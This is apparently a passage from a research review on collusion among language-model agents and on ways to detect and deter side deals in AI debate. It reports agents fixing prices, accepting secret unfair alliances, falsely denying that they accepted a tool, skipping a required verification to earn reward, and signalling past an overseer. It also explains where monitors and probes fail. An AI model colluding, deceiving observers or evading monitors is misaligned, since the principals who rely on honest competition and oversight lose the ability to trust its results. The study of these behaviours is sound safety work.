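Language-model agents often collude without paying each other, especially when a few agents interact repeatedly and can see each other's past actions. Small changes to the set-up can weaken or end the collusion. Collusion without payments limits how much difference a side bet can make, because the bet can only remove effort the agents would otherwise have put into competing.

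The experiments in this section study collusion in general, mostly in simulated markets, and none includes a side bet or a debate. They also differ in how strongly the prompt pushed agents to collude. Some prompts told agents to protect a partner, some offered a secret channel for collusion, and others only set a goal such as profit.

### Collusion that nobody asked for

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) gave an early demonstration of unprompted collusion. Two agents repeatedly set prices for competing firms. Their instructions were to pursue long-term profit and did not mention cooperation or price wars. The agents could not communicate, and nobody told them that their rival was a machine. Prices still rose quickly above the competitive level, and the August 2026 version of the paper reports the same result with GPT-5.2.

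The wording of the prompt affected prices and profits. When the prompt repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, the firms together earned almost as much as a monopolist would. When it mentioned that a lower price could increase sales, prices were lower, though still above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues also rewound some games and replaced an agent's reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged substantially more, so reasoning about price wars was at least part of the cause of the high prices.

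### How easily collusion breaks down

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* provides the main contrary evidence. In its experiments, copies of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model sold the same product, which cost $1 per unit to supply, for up to 1,000 rounds. The sellers saw their own results and their rivals' past prices but had to work out demand for themselves. With two sellers, the competitive price was $1.47 and the price that maximised their joint profit was about $1.92.

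Two copies told to value future profits highly settled at $1.80 in all ten runs, while two told to consider only the current round settled at $1.47. The researchers then changed one thing at a time.

| Sellers | Average price | Increase over $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient copies | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% |
| One cannot see its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
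| One replaced by a simple learning program | $1.58 | 8% |
| One replaced by the same program with its learning switched off | $1.51 | 2% |
| One replaced by a smaller language model | $1.78 | 21% |
| Three patient copies | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient copies | $1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient copies | $1.51 | 3% |

Most of these differences lowered prices. A short-sighted seller undercuts its rival regardless of the later consequences. A seller that can't see its rival's prices can't punish a price cut, and in these runs it also ignored its rival's attempts to raise prices. The simple learning program never settled into a stable pattern with the language model. Only the difference in model size left collusion almost intact. The larger model held a steady price and the smaller one learned to follow it, although this took 458 rounds on average instead of 195.

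The results for three or more sellers look more reassuring than they should, because the competitive price falls as sellers join. Under the study's demand formula, it is about $1.37 with three sellers, $1.33 with four and $1.31 with five. Actual prices were 46%, 23% and 15% above those levels. Three sellers charged the full monopoly price, which is $2.00 under the same formula. Five sellers never agreed on a price, but they still charged more than the competitive price.

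Collusion was also less fragile in a more capable model. Two patient copies of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini charged $2.31, 57% above the competitive price. Making one of them short-sighted reduced the markup to 36%, and hiding the rival's prices from one reduced it to 42%. Both are higher than the 22% that two well-matched DeepSeek copies reached. There were only five runs of each kind, but the gaps are large.

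But a higher price doesn't always mean more successful collusion. GPT-5-mini's price of $2.31 was well above the one that would have earned the pair the most. The demand formula implies that each copy made only about 7% more profit than it would have by competing, whereas the DeepSeek copies, at $1.80, each made about 47% more.

The most effective remedy was to instruct the agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how. Two patient copies of GPT-5-mini then charged $1.04, barely above cost. A firm that profits from high prices has little reason to add such an instruction, but the principal of a debate does have a reason. The instruction may not always work. *Sticky Collusion* cites another simulated market in which a rule that existed only in the prompt was unreliable.

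The way a company connects a model to its market also affects prices, and an inspector who read only the prompt and tested only the underlying model would miss this effect. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied markets where the cheapest seller wins every customer and simple learning programs usually lower their prices towards cost. Language models kept prices high in these markets when they chose one price per round and saw a full record of their rivals' prices. Prices moved towards the competitive level when the models instead saw a summary of their own profits and periodically set the odds of charging each price. Bichler and colleagues suggest that a full record makes a shared high price easy to maintain.

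### Sellers that can talk

The pricing agents above could signal only through their prices, whereas *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) studied sellers that could talk to each other. Five sellers and five buyers, all language models, traded metal for 30 rounds. A lot cost each seller $80 and was worth $100 to each buyer, so the competitive price was $90. In most conditions, each seller could send the other sellers one message per round. The prompt didn't say what the messages were for, though the researchers expected capable models to take the channel as a nudge towards collusion.

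| GPT-4.1 sellers | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

Sellers that could talk asked for higher and more similar prices, and their private plans contained more signs of coordination. The effect on actual trades is less certain, because the error ranges for the first two prices overlap. Talking also didn't clearly make the sellers richer. The averages imply that they sold roughly 43 of a possible 150 lots when they could talk and 79 when they couldn't, because buyers often declined to pay what they asked.

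The overseer was another language model that read the sellers' messages and scored them for collusion. The sellers knew about the overseer and had been warned that they could lose their licences. If it gave the highest score, it cut all later messages to five characters. Average prices fell by about $4, even though some sellers kept trying to coordinate with single characters such as a downward arrow.

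In the sessions with pressure, the chief executive sent a message threatening to decommission sellers that did not maintain healthy margins. Prices in these sessions rose to about $96, and the overseer made almost no difference to them. But the chief executive also told sellers that management was tracking the average price of their trades. That would have given even a seller acting alone good reason to refuse low offers, so the high prices are not clear evidence of collusion. Agrawal and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.

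The choice of model had a smaller effect. In a separate set of sessions, the average trade price was $91.44 for GPT-4.1 sellers, $88.63 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers and $89.37 for a mixed group.

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares 13 models from 2025. Three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds and could send each other messages. They were told to maximise profit and given no hint about coordinating. All the models formed price-fixing agreements in some games, and some sellers took turns to win the best trades. Another model, OpenAI's o3, scored each game for illegal conduct. The share of games scoring at least 7 out of 10 ranged from 19% for a version of Grok 3 to 75% for Grok 4. Models that reason at length before answering tended to score higher. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, for example, reached 71%, compared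 with 26% for its V3 model.

These percentages are rough, because one of the 13 models did the scoring and some of the conduct it flagged was a buyer and a seller agreeing on a price, which is close to ordinary bargaining. The prompt also described each agent as a mere "execution algorithm" and assigned risk checks to another system, which may have made the agents less cautious. The quoted messages are better evidence than the scores, since in many of them a seller openly proposes a minimum price to its rivals.

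A newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, has behaved similarly in a simulated business. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the testing company Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that the model had proposed common prices to rival agents and later written that its coordination had worked.

### Offers of a secret alliance

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* tests whether models accept an open invitation to collude in two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and claim they match a target card. Only the next player can challenge the claim, and whoever loses the challenge is more likely to be eliminated. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans the river.

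The researchers offered an agent one of two tools to share with a partner of its choice, and told it that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. One was a private message channel, and the other was a stream of strategic hints, which in Liar's Bar were instructions not to challenge each other. Partners who followed the hints were colluding as instructed, while those with the channel had to make their own agreements to collude.

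Ten of the twelve models in the main experiment accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused, but these two models often accepted the same private tool when the offer described it neutrally instead of calling it unfair. The wording also strongly affected the responses of four newer models.

| Model | Channel, called unfair | Channel, neutral wording | Hints, called unfair | Hints, neutral wording |
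|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Newer models are thus more likely to refuse an offer explicitly described as unfair, but someone proposing a side deal has no reason to describe it that way. Wording could also help the principal. When the offer explicitly mentioned ethical concerns, the larger models among the original twelve accepted at most 16% of the time.

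Claude Sonnet 5 refused even the neutral offers whenever the prompt mentioned an outside evaluator, including one that couldn't see its decision. When the observer could see only the model's public report, Sonnet 5 always denied having accepted a tool. The two GPT models sometimes denied it, and Claude Opus 5 never did.

An alliance needs two willing partners, which gives some protection against collusion. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer, but it usually chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner, and Claude refused. Only 30% of GPT-4.1's attempts to set up a private channel and 3% of its attempts to share hints succeeded.

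In tests with four small open models, forming an alliance changed how the agents played. In Liar's Bar, the private channel cut the rate at which allies challenged other players from 97.6% to 30.7%, while they bluffed only slightly more often. Their average score rose from about 10 points per game to 32. About three-quarters of their messages contained a promise not to challenge each other. In Cleanup, players outside the alliance almost stopped earning points.

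### Collusion that outlasts its reward

*Sticky Collusion* examines a different kind of cooperation, in which two agents approve each other's work. Each agent checks a piece of code for bugs and then accepts or rejects its partner's result. The rules allow an agent to accept only after reading its partner's complete log. The logs are at least 2,000 characters long, but each message is limited to 200, so an agent that follows the rules has to reject. However, the principal awards 10 points for each verdict that correctly judges the partner's result, which usually favours accepting. The agents don't pay each other. The study counts it as collusion when both accept.

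The game comes from earlier work by Shi, Zhang and Yang, who found collusion in 94% of runs across ten models, according to *Sticky Collusion*. Some pairs openly agreed to ignore the rule, while in others one agent privately decided to relax it.

The new study saved 15 pairs of agents from each of three models just after the pairs began colluding, then restarted them under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents then accepted.

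| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty and an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and past messages are deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Reward stops and all memory is wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs of agents that had never received a reward never colluded. Once collusion had started, though, the agents' memory was enough to keep it going, and deleting part of that memory often did not end it.

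Replacing one agent with a fresh copy ended the collusion if the reward had already stopped, because the newcomer always followed the rule. The agent that stayed still accepted unverified work in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts, depending on the model. If the reward continued, collusion often returned. GPT-6-Luna pairs with one experienced agent colluded within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer came from another developer.

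"Collusion" may be too strong a word for how this behaviour begins. The agents faced a rule about evidence that they could not satisfy without rejecting good work, and the study calls accepting a summary a reasonable adaptation. Agents that had stopped following the rule still rejected bad work when they could see the evidence. When the researchers lifted the message limit and planted errors in one agent's work, its experienced partners accepted only 2 of 135 faulty results.

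*PROVE* (2026) traces this collusion to the lesson agents draw from feedback. An agent rejects its partner's work, learns that the work was correct, and concludes that it should relax the rule. Training against that conclusion reduced collusion from 65% to 1%, with no detectable change in the agents' task performance.

It is unclear whether price-fixing would persist in the same way. *Sticky Collusion* tested this in two market games, but even fresh GPT-6-Luna agents did not price competitively, so the researchers could not distinguish lasting collusion from what the model would have done anyway.

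### From markets to debates

The pricing experiments are good evidence that language models can learn to collude profitably and keep doing so, but they provide little evidence about whether debaters could profit from colluding. Colluding sellers gain at the buyers' expense, while two debaters with a fixed prize need another source of gain, such as saved effort.

If effort is costly, it does. In the earlier example, Alice and Bob each net 3.75 points by competing, 5 if neither tries and 6.25 for breaking that truce once. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* gives a formula for how much two agents must value the next round, relative to the current one, to keep such a truce without any agreement:

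(gain from breaking it once) / (payoff from breaking it − payoff from competing).

For Alice and Bob, this is 1.25/2.5, or one half. Breaking the truce earns 1.25 points now and loses 1.25 in every later debate, so each debater only has to expect one more debate with the other. They had to expect four more to honour a 5-point side bet without enforcement. An unspoken truce is therefore easier to sustain than a bet in a long series of debates. An enforced bet adds most in a single debate, where the truce would collapse.

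The formula also shows that a truce is harder to sustain when the agents are less likely to notice a breach. If each debater had only a one in four chance of noticing that the other had attacked, both would have to value the next debate at least 80% as much as the current one for the truce to last. In practice, a debater would probably notice, because it can read every attack on its own answer.

A debate judge is less able to limit collusion than the buyers in Agrawal and colleagues' auction. Those buyers could see that prices were high and decline to trade, which limited what the sellers gained. A judge can't insist on hearing an objection that neither debater has mentioned.

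Liar's Bar is the closest of these games to debate and red-teaming, because a challenge is the only check on a false claim. Allies mostly stopped making challenges, but they were winning points from two other players, and a pair of debaters has no other players to win points from. The allies were also small models, and the tool they used to form alliances was an explicit invitation to collude. A fairer test of unprompted collusion would give two debaters a long series of debates, a memory of earlier ones and no private channel, then measure whether they expose fewer planted errors over time.

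## How can a hidden side deal be detected?

A monitor can look for a side deal in payment records, in what the agents do and write, and in the computations inside the models. A principal can also vary the prize and see whether the agents change their behavior.

No known study has tried to detect a side bet between AI debaters. The available evidence concerns collusion in general, and most of it comes from groups of three or more agents, where a monitor can compare the suspects with bystanders. A debate has no bystanders, so several of the best-tested methods don't work there.

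### Payments

A principal that controls the agents' accounts can compare each transfer with the verdicts. A side bet shows up as points moving from the winner to the loser after each debate.

The monitor should check individual transfers, not just balances. Suppose two evenly matched debaters bet 2 points on each of 100 debates. They transfer 200 points in total, but most of the payments cancel out, so each debater typically ends up within about 20 points of where it started. But if they settle up only every few months, as the stamp dealers did, the record shows one small payment with no obvious link to any verdict.

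The records also need to come from a source that the agents can't alter. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on language models that trade and ranks evidence about them roughly as an auditor would, with the agent's own explanation lowest and records held by an exchange or broker highest. In an invented example, a trading agent reports buying 3,000 shares while the broker's statement shows 2,800. None of the studies reviewed recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision, such as the agent's inputs, memory, messages and authorisation. A log may therefore show that Bob paid Alice without showing what the payment was for.

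The monitor can then check whether Alice treats Bob better because he paid, as some leaders in the bribery games did with free riders who paid them. It could compare the share of planted errors she exposes against opponents who have paid her with the share she exposes against those who haven't. A gap would be suspicious, but the payers might differ in other ways. For example, if the same company runs Alice and Bob, he might pay her for legitimate work, and she might miss his errors because she tends to make the same ones. Comparing her record against Bob before and after his first payment would rule out some of these explanations.

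Payment records won't show that debaters are trading concessions, as the sumo wrestlers did, so a monitor would have to look for returned favours in the results. The records also won't show promises that change behaviour without anyone paying, like the one in the game of Chicken.

### Actions

Poker players can collude without breaking any rule of play. For instance, one might raise whenever a partner raises, which drives other players out of the hand. *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling, 2013) presents a way to find such partnerships without specifying in advance what they look like.

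The method estimates how much each player can expect to win before and after every move, and credits the change to whoever moved. It counts gains and losses from the dealing of cards separately. The results go into a collusion table, like this one for a single hand.

| | A's moves | B's moves | C's moves | Luck | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on A | −3 | +13 | +1 | −20 | −9 |
| Effect on B | +8 | −6 | +2 | −25 | −21 |
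| Effect on C | −5 | −7 | −3 | +45 | +30 |

(The paper prints +2 for the effect of C's moves on A, but its own totals require +1.)

A and B both lost money on this hand because the cards favoured C, but their moves helped each other. Mazrooei and colleagues measure this help in two ways. The total impact score adds up how the pair's moves affected their own and each other's winnings, which gives −3 + 13 + 8 − 6 = 12. The marginal impact score measures how much better each player treats its partner than everyone else. A's moves gained B 8 and cost C 5, a difference of 13. B's moves gained A 13 and cost C 7, a difference of 20. The pair's marginal impact score is therefore 33, while the other two pairs have negative scores.

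Mazrooei and colleagues tested the method on 14 poker programs, with every group of three playing a million hands of a simplified game. Two pairs were colluders, programmed to value a partner's winnings 90% as much as their own. The researchers ranked all 91 possible pairs four times, combining each of two ways of estimating expected winnings with each of two scores. Both colluding pairs came in the top four every time. One of those pairs consisted of weak players who lost money overall, so a search for suspiciously high winnings would have missed them.

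The other pairs in the top four were innocent in a sense, since they included programs that always favoured whoever sat on a particular side of them, regardless of who it was. Mazrooei and colleagues therefore present the scores as a way to decide whom to investigate, not as proof. The method also needs a lot of data, although it still worked with 100,000 hands per group.

Neither the total impact score nor the marginal impact score works for a debate. Two players compete for a fixed prize, so any move that helps one hurts the other equally. Each column of the table therefore adds up to zero, and the total impact score is always zero. The marginal impact score compares the partner with the average of the other players, but a two-player debate has no other players.

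#### Regret

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures collusion by how much agents could have gained by acting differently. An agent's regret is the extra reward it would have received from its best available action if the other agents' actions had stayed the same. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside a suspected coalition minus the average regret of those inside it. If the outsiders could each have gained 4 more points and the insiders only 1, the coalition advantage is 3.

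The researchers applied this to teams of language models that were supposed to cooperate on tasks such as scheduling meetings or moving patients between hospitals. They gave two team members a secret channel and compared the results with those of teams that had only a public channel. They also had another model read the messages and score them for collusion from 0 to 5. The table shows how many of the 19 models tested moved towards collusion on each measure.

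| Instructions to the pair | Coalition advantage rose | Message score rose by at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Work for the whole team | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Maximise the pair's joint reward | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues interpret the first row as a sign of hidden collusion, which appears in actions but rarely in messages, but the evidence is weak. If the secret channel made no difference, about half the models would still show some increase by chance, and 11 or more of 19 would do so about one time in three. The figure of 15 is much harder to attribute to chance.

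The study also found what it calls collusion on paper, where agents used their messages to plan collusion but often didn't carry it out. A monitor that reads only messages would flag these agents even if they did little harm. A suspected pair's actions and messages therefore need to be checked separately.

A monitor can use coalition advantage only if it knows which agents might be in the coalition and the tasks are simple enough to calculate each agent's best action. In this experiment, the secret channel also gave the pair another way to communicate, so some of their advantage may have come from better coordination rather than secrecy.

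Regret can still be useful in a debate, where a hedged debater should have high regret because it gives up official points. The colluders in these teams had low regret because their deal brought them more of the measured reward. To estimate a debater's regret, the principal could collect arguments from a trusted model, as in the proposed checks for exploration hacking, and have the judge decide the debate again with each one added. High regret alone wouldn't prove bad faith, but it would be more suspicious if the debater regularly found such arguments when it worked by itself.

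#### Actions that move together

A simpler approach is to check whether one agent's actions help to predict another's. *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games* (Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava, 2022) does this with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one action reduces uncertainty about the other. In rock-paper-scissors, the mutual information is zero if two players choose independently, and log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, if they choose each option equally often but always match. The method detected different levels of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors, and the paper also extends it to poker.

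Debaters are supposed to respond to each other, so their statements will be related whether or not they have a deal. The monitor would need to know how closely related two honest debaters' statements usually are. A deal to leave points out might make the statements less related than that.

Even a clear pattern can have an innocent cause. *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes two programs in a 2005 tournament that kept cooperating with certain opponents that defected, which raised those opponents' scores. This looked like collusion, but an error-correction rule in the opponents' programs had triggered the cooperation. The paper concludes that collusion is essentially undetectable when the behaviour that triggers it would also be reasonable for a program playing to win. Similarly, it is often reasonable for a debater to drop a weak objection.

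### Messages and stated reasoning

Language models can read far more messages than people can, but they miss collusion that the agents don't discuss openly. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) introduces NARCBench, a set of tests that includes a blackjack game in which two players secretly share card information through ordinary table talk. Models that read the conversation couldn't tell colluding games from honest ones without examples of the type of code the players used. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet examples of collusion from a different task, it caught 11 of 20 colluding games.

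A more basic limit is that the public discussion may contain little evidence of collusion. In the main experiment of *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026), committees of three to eight copies of a language model discussed a decision for four rounds and then voted. Some members had secret instructions to steer the committee towards the worse option. Two other models read the public discussion before the vote. With the alarm set so that only 1% of innocent discussions triggered it, one model caught 10% of the attempts and the other caught 25%. In 57% of attempts, no colluder had publicly argued for the worse option before the vote. *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026) similarly tested whether monitors reading a public conversation could spot would-be colluders identifying each other. When false alarms were kept low, most monitors missed more than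 half of the successful attempts.

In a debate, the monitor would have to find the objection that a hedged debater left out. If the monitor could do that reliably, the principal might not need the second debater.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor may be able to read it. This reasoning is faithful if it reflects what determines the model's behaviour. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) shows that looking for agents whose stated reasoning doesn't match their behaviour can miss collusion.

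In one study, researchers had nine language models set prices for competing firms, usually for 300 rounds at a time. They compared the causes and effects each model described with the relationships in the data. For example, if a model wrote that its rival's price affected its own, they checked whether the rival's past prices helped predict the model's next price. They also checked whether models that described themselves as cooperative or competitive priced accordingly. They measured collusion by profit, with 0 for competitive profits and 1 for monopoly profits.

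| Model | Collusion, two firms | Collusion, three firms | Faithfulness, two firms (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 |

GPT-5 gave the most accurate account of what influenced its prices, yet it earned profits above the competitive level in both markets. An auditor looking for unfaithful reasoning would have had little reason to investigate it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 colluded most and described the influences on its prices less accurately, but was open about its intention to cooperate. Across all nine models, the study found no significant relationship between how faithfully a model explained its prices and how much it colluded.

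The study's results don't fully support its subtitle, which states that monitoring reasoning cannot detect collusion. Lee and Park acknowledge that a regulator could have identified the Claude models' coordination by reading their reasoning. They tested whether the reasoning was accurate, not whether a monitor looking for collusion could find it there. Their results show that accurate reasoning is not evidence that models are competing honestly, so they recommend auditing prices in addition to monitoring reasoning.

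The same distinction would apply to a debater with a side bet. If Alice writes that losing would matter little to her because of her deal with Bob, a monitor that checks for deals will catch her, but one that checks only for accuracy will not. If she writes only that the passport problem is too minor to mention, neither monitor will reveal much.

### Activations

A monitor with access to the models can look at their activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. A probe is a small program trained to recognise a pattern in these numbers. In principle, a probe can detect a plan that an agent never puts into words.

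Rose and colleagues trained probes on the main part of NARCBench, in which four agents sit on a committee and two of them secretly work together to steer its vote. A probe scores each agent on how much its activations resemble a colluder's. The researchers combined the four scores in several ways. One method uses the highest score. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest from the average of the two highest, so scores of 3, 3, 0 and 0 give a result of 3. They also tried methods that compare the activations directly.

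The results are AUROC scores. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen colluding group higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On the blackjack game, which the probes had not seen in training, the best method for each of four models reached 0.99 to 1.00. No single method was best on every task.

The probes did less well when nobody had told the agents to collude, and transferred only partly to other researchers' experiments in which collusion had emerged by itself. This matters for side bets, which agents might also arrange without instruction. Text monitors would also work poorly in such cases. In one of these experiments, the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 colluding episodes.

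#### Detection without examples

A probe must be trained on examples of collusion, and a principal may have none for a new kind of deal. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) proposes J-PACT, a method that doesn't need such examples. It translates each agent's activations into a weighted list of words that the model is disposed to output, whether or not it outputs them. It then looks for concepts that two agents share more strongly with each other than with the rest of the group.

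For each concept, the method multiplies the two suspects' weights and takes the square root. It then subtracts the average result for pairs of one suspect and one outsider to get the contrast. In a constructed example, the concept of concealment has a weight of 0.04 for Alice and 0.09 for Bob, the two suspects, and 0.01 for each of two outsiders. The result for Alice and Bob is √(0.04 × 0.09) = 0.06. The result is 0.02 for Alice with each outsider and 0.03 for Bob with each outsider, an average of 0.025. The contrast for Alice and Bob is therefore 0.06 − 0.025 = 0.035.

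Molinari and Bettineschi compared J-PACT with NARCBench's trained probes on four models. These are the average AUROC scores.

| Task | Trained probes | J-PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Committee decisions | 0.993 | 0.921 |
| Blackjack | 0.999 | 0.991 |
| Other tasks, with agents in different roles | 0.729 | 0.519 |

J-PACT scored 0.781 after observing one round of committee discussion and 0.921 after three. When it detected collusion in a committee of four agents, it separated the two colluding agents from the two honest ones 99% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. But it can't identify which pair is colluding.

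J-PACT did poorly on the last group of tasks partly because it assumes that the agents run on the same model and have similar roles. If their roles differ, two honest agents with related jobs may share concepts that the others don't, just as colluding agents may. J-PACT also had only one observation of each agent in those tasks.

J-PACT can't be used on a single debate between two agents, because its formula divides by the number of agents minus two, which is zero. Subtracting the lowest scores from the highest also fails, since two colluding debaters might both score 3 and leave a difference of zero. The highest score alone would still work if the probe had learned to recognise collusion.

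#### What the probes recognise

Mohsin and Rahman argue that the probes mostly detect the instruction to collude, not the decision to collude. In NARCBench, every colluder had received secret instructions and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the instructions. The researchers therefore added agents that received the same instructions but refused to follow them.

A probe trained in the same way as NARCBench's could not separate these refusers from colluders (its AUROC was 0.46, about the same as guessing). The researchers then trained a new probe with refusers among the honest examples, and it separated the two groups perfectly. But when the researchers removed the secret instructions and private messages from the text the model was processing, the new probe's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. Some of that fall may be because the altered text was unlike anything in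 the probe's training data, but the probe had evidently relied heavily on the instructions.

The timing of a test can also make a detector look better than it is. A rule that only checked whether anyone had voted for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it. Tests of debate monitors could have the same flaw if they counted a deal as successful only when the judge reached the wrong verdict, and then let the monitor see the verdict.

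Activations can still be useful despite this critique. Mohsin and Rahman also gave agents identical instructions and let each decide whether to collude. A probe trained on these choices still separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73 after the researchers removed the instructions. In another test, they trained the goal of colluding into some agents' weights, without instructions, and their probes identified those agents with an AUROC of 0.995.

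This suggests a way to build a probe for side bets. Researchers could offer many debaters the same bet and train the probe to distinguish those that accept from those that refuse. Every debater would have read the offer, so the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting it. The researchers would also need to check whether the debaters that accepted then argued less well, since an agent can agree to a deal and ignore it.

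### Varying the prize

A principal could also test for a hedge by varying the official prize at random and measuring whether the debaters' effort changes. This would not require seeing any payment, private message or activation. The proposal comes from the earlier model, and no one is known to have tried it.

In that model, effort is (*D* − 2*s*)/(2*c*), where *D* is the prize, *s* is what the winner gives the loser and *c* is the cost of effort. With *c* = 10, the debaters would respond to three different prizes as follows.

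| Side bet | Effort for a prize of 8 | Prize of 10 | Prize of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Winner gives 20% of the prize | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Winner gives half of the prize | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Winner gives 2 points | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Winner gives 5 points | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

Debaters who split every prize equally have no reason to react, because they receive the same amount whether they win or lose. If they share a smaller percentage, they still react, but less strongly.

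A bet of a fixed number of points is harder to recognise. It lowers effort at every prize, but as long as the debaters are making some effort, each additional point in the prize still raises effort by the full amount. If a 5-point bet exactly hedges a 10-point prize, a prize of 12 points gives the debaters a reason to compete again. The principal should therefore check the level of effort as well as how it responds to the prize, and announce the prize only after the debaters can no longer agree on terms.

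The principal could again measure effort by the share of planted errors that the debaters expose. Suppose this share equals effort in the table. Without a deal, it would rise from 40% at the lowest prize to 60% at the highest, and about 100 debates at each prize would usually be enough to detect the rise. A partial hedge is much harder to identify. Distinguishing a pair that shares 20% of the prize from an honest pair would take roughly 1,100 debates per pair at each of the two prizes.

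A flat response has several innocent explanations. The debaters may already be making their maximum effort, or effort may be no burden to them. They may not believe the announced prize, or they may argue well out of habit. Language models often ignore a reward they only read about, as the experiment with promised payments found. Some training methods also rescale rewards so that differences in prize size disappear. The planted errors may also be so obvious that the debaters always find them, or so subtle that they never do.

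The principal can rule out most of these explanations by also having Alice debate recorded answers of similar difficulty, where she has no opponent to make a deal with. If she ignores the prize in both settings, the cause is probably something about her or the test. If she responds to the prize against the recordings but not against Bob, a deal becomes more likely.

Debaters who knew about the test could fake a response to the prize by working harder when it was high. They would then have to expose more errors in those debates, so hiding the deal would take some of the effort that the deal was meant to save. The test would also miss a bet on just a few contests.

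### False alarms

Even an accurate monitor will raise mostly false alarms if side deals are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 contests involve a deal, and a monitor detects 90% of deals but raises an alarm in 5% of honest contests. It will catch 9 of the 10 deals and raise about 50 false alarms among the other 990 contests, so about 15% of its alarms will be real.

The false-alarm rate matters more here than the detection rate. If the monitor caught all 10 deals, 17% of its alarms would be real. If it still caught 9 but raised false alarms in only 1% of honest contests, 48% of its alarms would be real.

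AUROC can obscure this problem because it summarises performance across every possible alarm threshold. In Mohsin and Rahman's committee experiment, the probe trained by NARCBench's method had an AUROC of 0.78 before the vote, but it caught only 6% of attempts when false alarms were limited to 1%. At those rates, it would find fewer than one of the 10 deals on average and raise about 10 false alarms. The probe trained on agents' own choices had an AUROC of 0.91 and caught 45% of attempts, so it would find 4 or 5 of the deals with the same number of false alarms.

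An alarm is therefore a better reason to investigate a debate than to punish the debaters. The principal could rerun the debate with a different opponent, inspect the payment records or apply a second monitor. If the second monitor had the same 90% and 5% rates and made its mistakes independently, about 8 real deals and 2 or 3 honest debates would trigger both alarms. About three-quarters of the debates flagged twice would then involve a real deal. The improvement would be much smaller if the same innocent behaviour triggered both monitors, such as a debater reading an offer of a bet and turning it down.

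## How can contests be designed so that side deals do not pay?

A side deal stops paying when an agent can earn more by exposing or avoiding it than by keeping it. A principal can arrange this by rewarding agents that report deals, fining agents it catches making them, or paying partly for results it can check itself. All these measures require the principal to verify something, and most also discourage some cooperation it wants.

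The theory in this section comes from economics and is mainly about payments between workers and their supervisors. The experiments are about collusion in general, among simulated firms and robots. No known experiment has tested any of these measures on AI debaters that bet on each other.

### Outbidding the bribe

Economists once tended to assume that supervisors tell the truth. *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009) describes an early model of supervision, from 1978, that makes this assumption. Tirole (1985) dropped the assumption in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*. Much of the later work on collusion inside organisations follows his paper, whose published version appeared in 1986.

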